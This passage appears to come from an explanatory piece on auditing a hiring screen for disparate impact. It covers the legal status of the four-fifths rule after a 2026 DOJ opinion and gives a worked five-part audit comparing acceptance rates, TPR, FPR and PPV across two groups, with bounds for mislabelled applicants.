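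The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared in June 2026. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* pointed out that the opinion changed neither the statute nor the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring their hiring tools. Even if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines as planned, other agencies could still apply them, according to an EEOC summary quoted in the National Law Review. An employer therefore has reason to keep calculating the ratio, but a pass or fail does not settle whether a screen is lawful or fair.

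### A report on the hiring screen

An auditor can avoid much of the circularity by first choosing metrics that suit the decision, then checking how far the data can support them. For the hiring screen, the report would have five parts.

1. **The true outcome and the population.** The outcome is whether an applicant would do the job well, and the assessors' verdict stands in for it. The population is everyone who applies. The main harm is rejecting qualified people, so TPR is the main metric, and the auditor sets a tolerance of 5 points before seeing any results.

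2. **The likely errors.** The auditor suspects that the assessors underrate Group 2. The random check of 200 of that group's 800 negative labels finds 25 qualified people, so the assessors probably missed between about 70 and 130. A similar check of 200 of Group 1's 500 finds none, so they probably missed no more than five there. Group 2's acceptance rate is 38% both in the employer's log and in the data, which gives no sign of missing people. The auditor assumes that nobody recorded as qualified is really unqualified, and the report says so.

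3. **Several metrics, with counts and intervals.** The gaps below are Group 1's rate minus Group 2's, in percentage points. The intervals treat the 2,000 applicants as a sample of the people who will apply in future.

| By the recorded labels | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 12 (8 to 16) |
| TPR | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 (−7 to 7) |
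| FPR | 100 of 500 (20%) | 220 of 800 (27.5%) | −7.5 (−12 to −3) |
| PPV | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 380 (42.1%) | 38 (32 to 44) |

4. **Bounds.** The first column of the next table allows for 70 to 130 missed people in Group 2, split in any way between those the screen accepted and those it rejected. The second uses the split in the relabelled sample, where the screen had accepted 20 of the 25. Scaled up, that means 80 missed people among the accepted and 20 among the rejected. Its intervals include chance variation in both the applicants and the relabelling, whereas the first column leaves chance out. Both treat Group 1's labels as correct, since five errors there would move its TPR by less than a point.

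| | Gap under any split | Gap using the relabelled sample (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 12 | 12 (8 to 16) |
| TPR | −8 to 32 | 0 (−7 to 7) |
| FPR | −13 to 7 | 0 (−5 to 5) |
| PPV | 4 to 38 | 17 (8 to 26) |

5. **The conclusions that survive.** The screen accepts fewer people from Group 2, and the people it accepts from that group are less often qualified. Both findings hold with either set of labels, though the PPV gap is less than half as large as the records suggest. The apparent gap in FPR does not survive, so the employer should not use it as a reason to raise Group 2's cut-off. The four-fifths result is less secure than it looks. The ratio is 0.76 for these applicants, but its interval for future ones runs from 0.69 to 0.84.

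The auditor found no sign that qualified people from Group 2 have a worse chance of an interview, but can't rule out a gap of 7 points, which exceeds the tolerance. Relabelling everyone would settle whether the gap exceeds the tolerance for these 2,000 applicants. For future applicants, it would only narrow the interval to about 6 points either way, so the employer would also need data on more people before it could claim that the screen meets the employer's own standard.
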